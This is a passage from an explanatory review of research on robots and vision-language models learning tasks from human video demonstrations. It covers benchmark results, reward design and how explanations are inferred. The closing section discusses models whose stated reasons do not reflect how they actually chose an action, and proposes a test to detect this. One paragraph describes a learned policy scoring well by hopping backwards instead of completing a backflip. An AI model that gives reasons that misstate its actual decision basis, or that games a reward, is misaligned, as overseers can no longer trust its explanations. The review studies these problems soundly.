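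The tested models were also trained policies that output movements directly, so the results may not apply to a system that writes a plan first. Each task has only one substitution per level, which makes it hard to know whether a different substitution would have caused the same collapse.

### Scoring the plan separately

*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the plan and the movements separately. Its benchmark contains 3,000 videos of people handling objects on a table, each with an instruction and a matching simulated scene. A vision-language model writes a plan from four actions (pick, place, open and close). To check the plan without a robot, a program applies it to a symbolic description of the scene and tests whether the objects end up where they should.

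Four people wrote plans for comparison. The best model was Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. These are the success rates on seven of the 14 types of task, and overall:

| What the plan must do | People | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the person's actions | 96.7% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Undo the actions in reverse order | 96.7% | 30.2% | 27.1% |
| Put objects back where they started | 100% | 31.2% | 36.9% |
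| Finish an incomplete task | 96.7% | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Correct the person's mistakes | 93.3% | 43.2% | 37.6% |
| Infer a task from gestures | 93.3% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Resolve an ambiguous instruction | 96.7% | 43.1% | 20.4% |
| All 14 types | 97.1% | 36.8% | 31.5% |

The models planned to undo someone's actions or put objects back about as well as they planned to repeat what they had seen, even though the video showed the person doing the opposite of these new tasks. Reaching a goal that wasn't demonstrated therefore doesn't seem to be their main difficulty, at least when the instruction states the goal. They probably struggle earlier, when working out which object went where.

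The seemingly encouraging scores for incomplete and mistaken demonstrations come from tests in which the instruction states the task. The model has to compare the video with a known goal, which is easier than inferring the goal from a failed attempt. The gesture tests come closer to testing goal inference, and both models did badly on them.

Li and colleagues sampled the videos at one frame per second, which could miss a quick press of a switch. A plan without the press would then look like a failure to understand the task. GPT-5.4's success rate also fell by 11 to 19.5 percentage points when the instruction referred to "the human's left" instead of the camera's left. *WatchAct* cannot fully separate such errors of perception from errors about the goal.

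In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model first infers a user's hidden preference from behaviour, then plans with an inferred preference in its prompt. In a separate test, it plans directly from the behaviour. Comparing the results indicates how much of the planning error comes from misjudging the preference.

Robot policies often fail even when given correct plans. With correct plans, π0.5 completed 21.5 percent of the *WatchAct* tasks in simulation, and the other three policies completed less than 2 percent. With Gemini's plans, π0.5 completed 16.3 percent. If planning and execution failed independently, the combined rate would be only $0.368 \times 0.215 \approx 8$ percent, so the two stages seem to succeed on many of the same tasks, probably the short ones. As the required plan grew from two actions to six, GPT-5.4's planning success fell from 36.7 to 7.2 percent, and π0.5's success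 with correct plans fell from 37.3 percent to zero.

When π0.5 was given correct plans on a real arm, it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials with familiar objects and instructions, and in 2 of 25 with unfamiliar ones. The robot would therefore have failed most of these trials even if it had explained the video perfectly.

Newer models may do better. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on picking up a red towel and a notebook. With a video of a person doing the task, the model succeeded in two of three trials for each object. Without the video, it failed all six. The instruction was the same in both conditions, so the video probably helped the model more with how to do the task than with what the goal was. On a harder task, removing and reinserting a plug, it failed all three trials with a video of a robot, but succeeded in two of three when it also had the robot's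 recorded actions.

### Learning from a failed attempt

The toddlers in Meltzoff's study pulled the dumbbell apart after watching an adult fail to do so. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) tried something similar with a simulated humanoid robot and six online clips of people failing at physical feats, including a backflip, a handstand and a walk along a log.

GPT-5 infers from a clip's frames what the person was trying to do. It then proposes three reward functions for that outcome and estimates when the attempt starts to go wrong. Training rewards the robot for copying the person's movements until about that time, and for approaching the intended outcome throughout. This produces a policy for one task rather than a written plan.

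The robot succeeded in at least 99 percent of attempts at kicking a target, scoring a goal and walking on the log. Its success rate was 75.8 percent for jumping onto a box, 56.3 percent for the handstand and 41.7 percent for the backflip. Policies trained with the same rewards but without the person's movements never succeeded at any of the six tasks. The robot therefore needed the person's movements as well as the inferred goal, because the failed attempt contained useful information about how to begin.

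The two weakest results had different causes. For the backflip, GPT-5 identified the right goal but wrote a reward that measured it poorly. The chosen reward gave only 5 percent of its weight to being upside down, so the robot could score well by hopping backwards and landing on its feet. For the handstand, GPT-5 estimated that the attempt went wrong after about 2.5 seconds, but the policy did best when it followed the video for 6.7 seconds, by which time the person was already upside down.

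The experiment is a limited test of goal inference. Idrees and Choi selected clips with a useful beginning and an outcome feasible in the simulator. They also wrote the success criteria by hand and used the success rates to choose among GPT-5's three rewards. This step would probably have eliminated any reward based on a misunderstanding. A robot that watched a technician fail would have no such criteria unless a person supplied them.

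### Missing explanations

EXPLAIN returns every top-level explanation that its knowledge base allows. A vision-language model usually returns one, with no guarantee that it evaluated the others. Asking again helps only if the right explanation is reasonably likely to come up. Ten independent answers will all miss it about 3 percent of the time if it appears in 30 percent of answers, but about 90 percent of the time if it appears in 1 percent.

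But EXPLAIN can't produce an intention that nobody stored, such as removing every faulty drive. A vision-language model might infer this intention from a single video, because red warning lights and faulty equipment often appear together in its training data. Such models are therefore useful for proposing explanations, even if something else should evaluate those explanations.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a pretrained model proposes short programs that might explain a demonstration, and a planner estimates how likely a person following each program would be to act as observed. Like SIPS, the method allows for a demonstrator who plans imperfectly. The planner can reject fluent but implausible proposals, but the method will miss the correct explanation if the model never proposes it.

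### Stated reasons and actual reasons

CERIL's planner takes the inferred intentions as input, so changing the explanation changes the task the robot carries out. In SeeDo, the written plan determines which functions the robot calls. But a vision-language model can output "remove drive two because its light is red" when it selected drive two for its position. Both criteria give the same plan in the demonstrated scene, so neither the plan nor the stated reason reveals the error.

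Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They had people evaluate a leading self-driving model that writes out its reasoning, and found that better reasoning did not consistently come with better driving. They then trained a policy by rewarding reasoning that was grounded in what the policy observed and coherent from step to step. On artificial test scenes with rare changes, this policy responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading policy.

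That reward only indirectly measures whether the stated reason produced the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) identifies a further gap in policies that write a plan before moving. The plan can be correct while the movements lead to a different result, as when a robot writes "pick up drive three" and then reaches for drive two.

At the dock, a researcher could test for both problems by moving the red light to slot three and changing nothing else. If the written plan still specifies drive two, the choice was not based on the light. If the plan specifies drive three but the gripper goes to drive two, the error is in execution.
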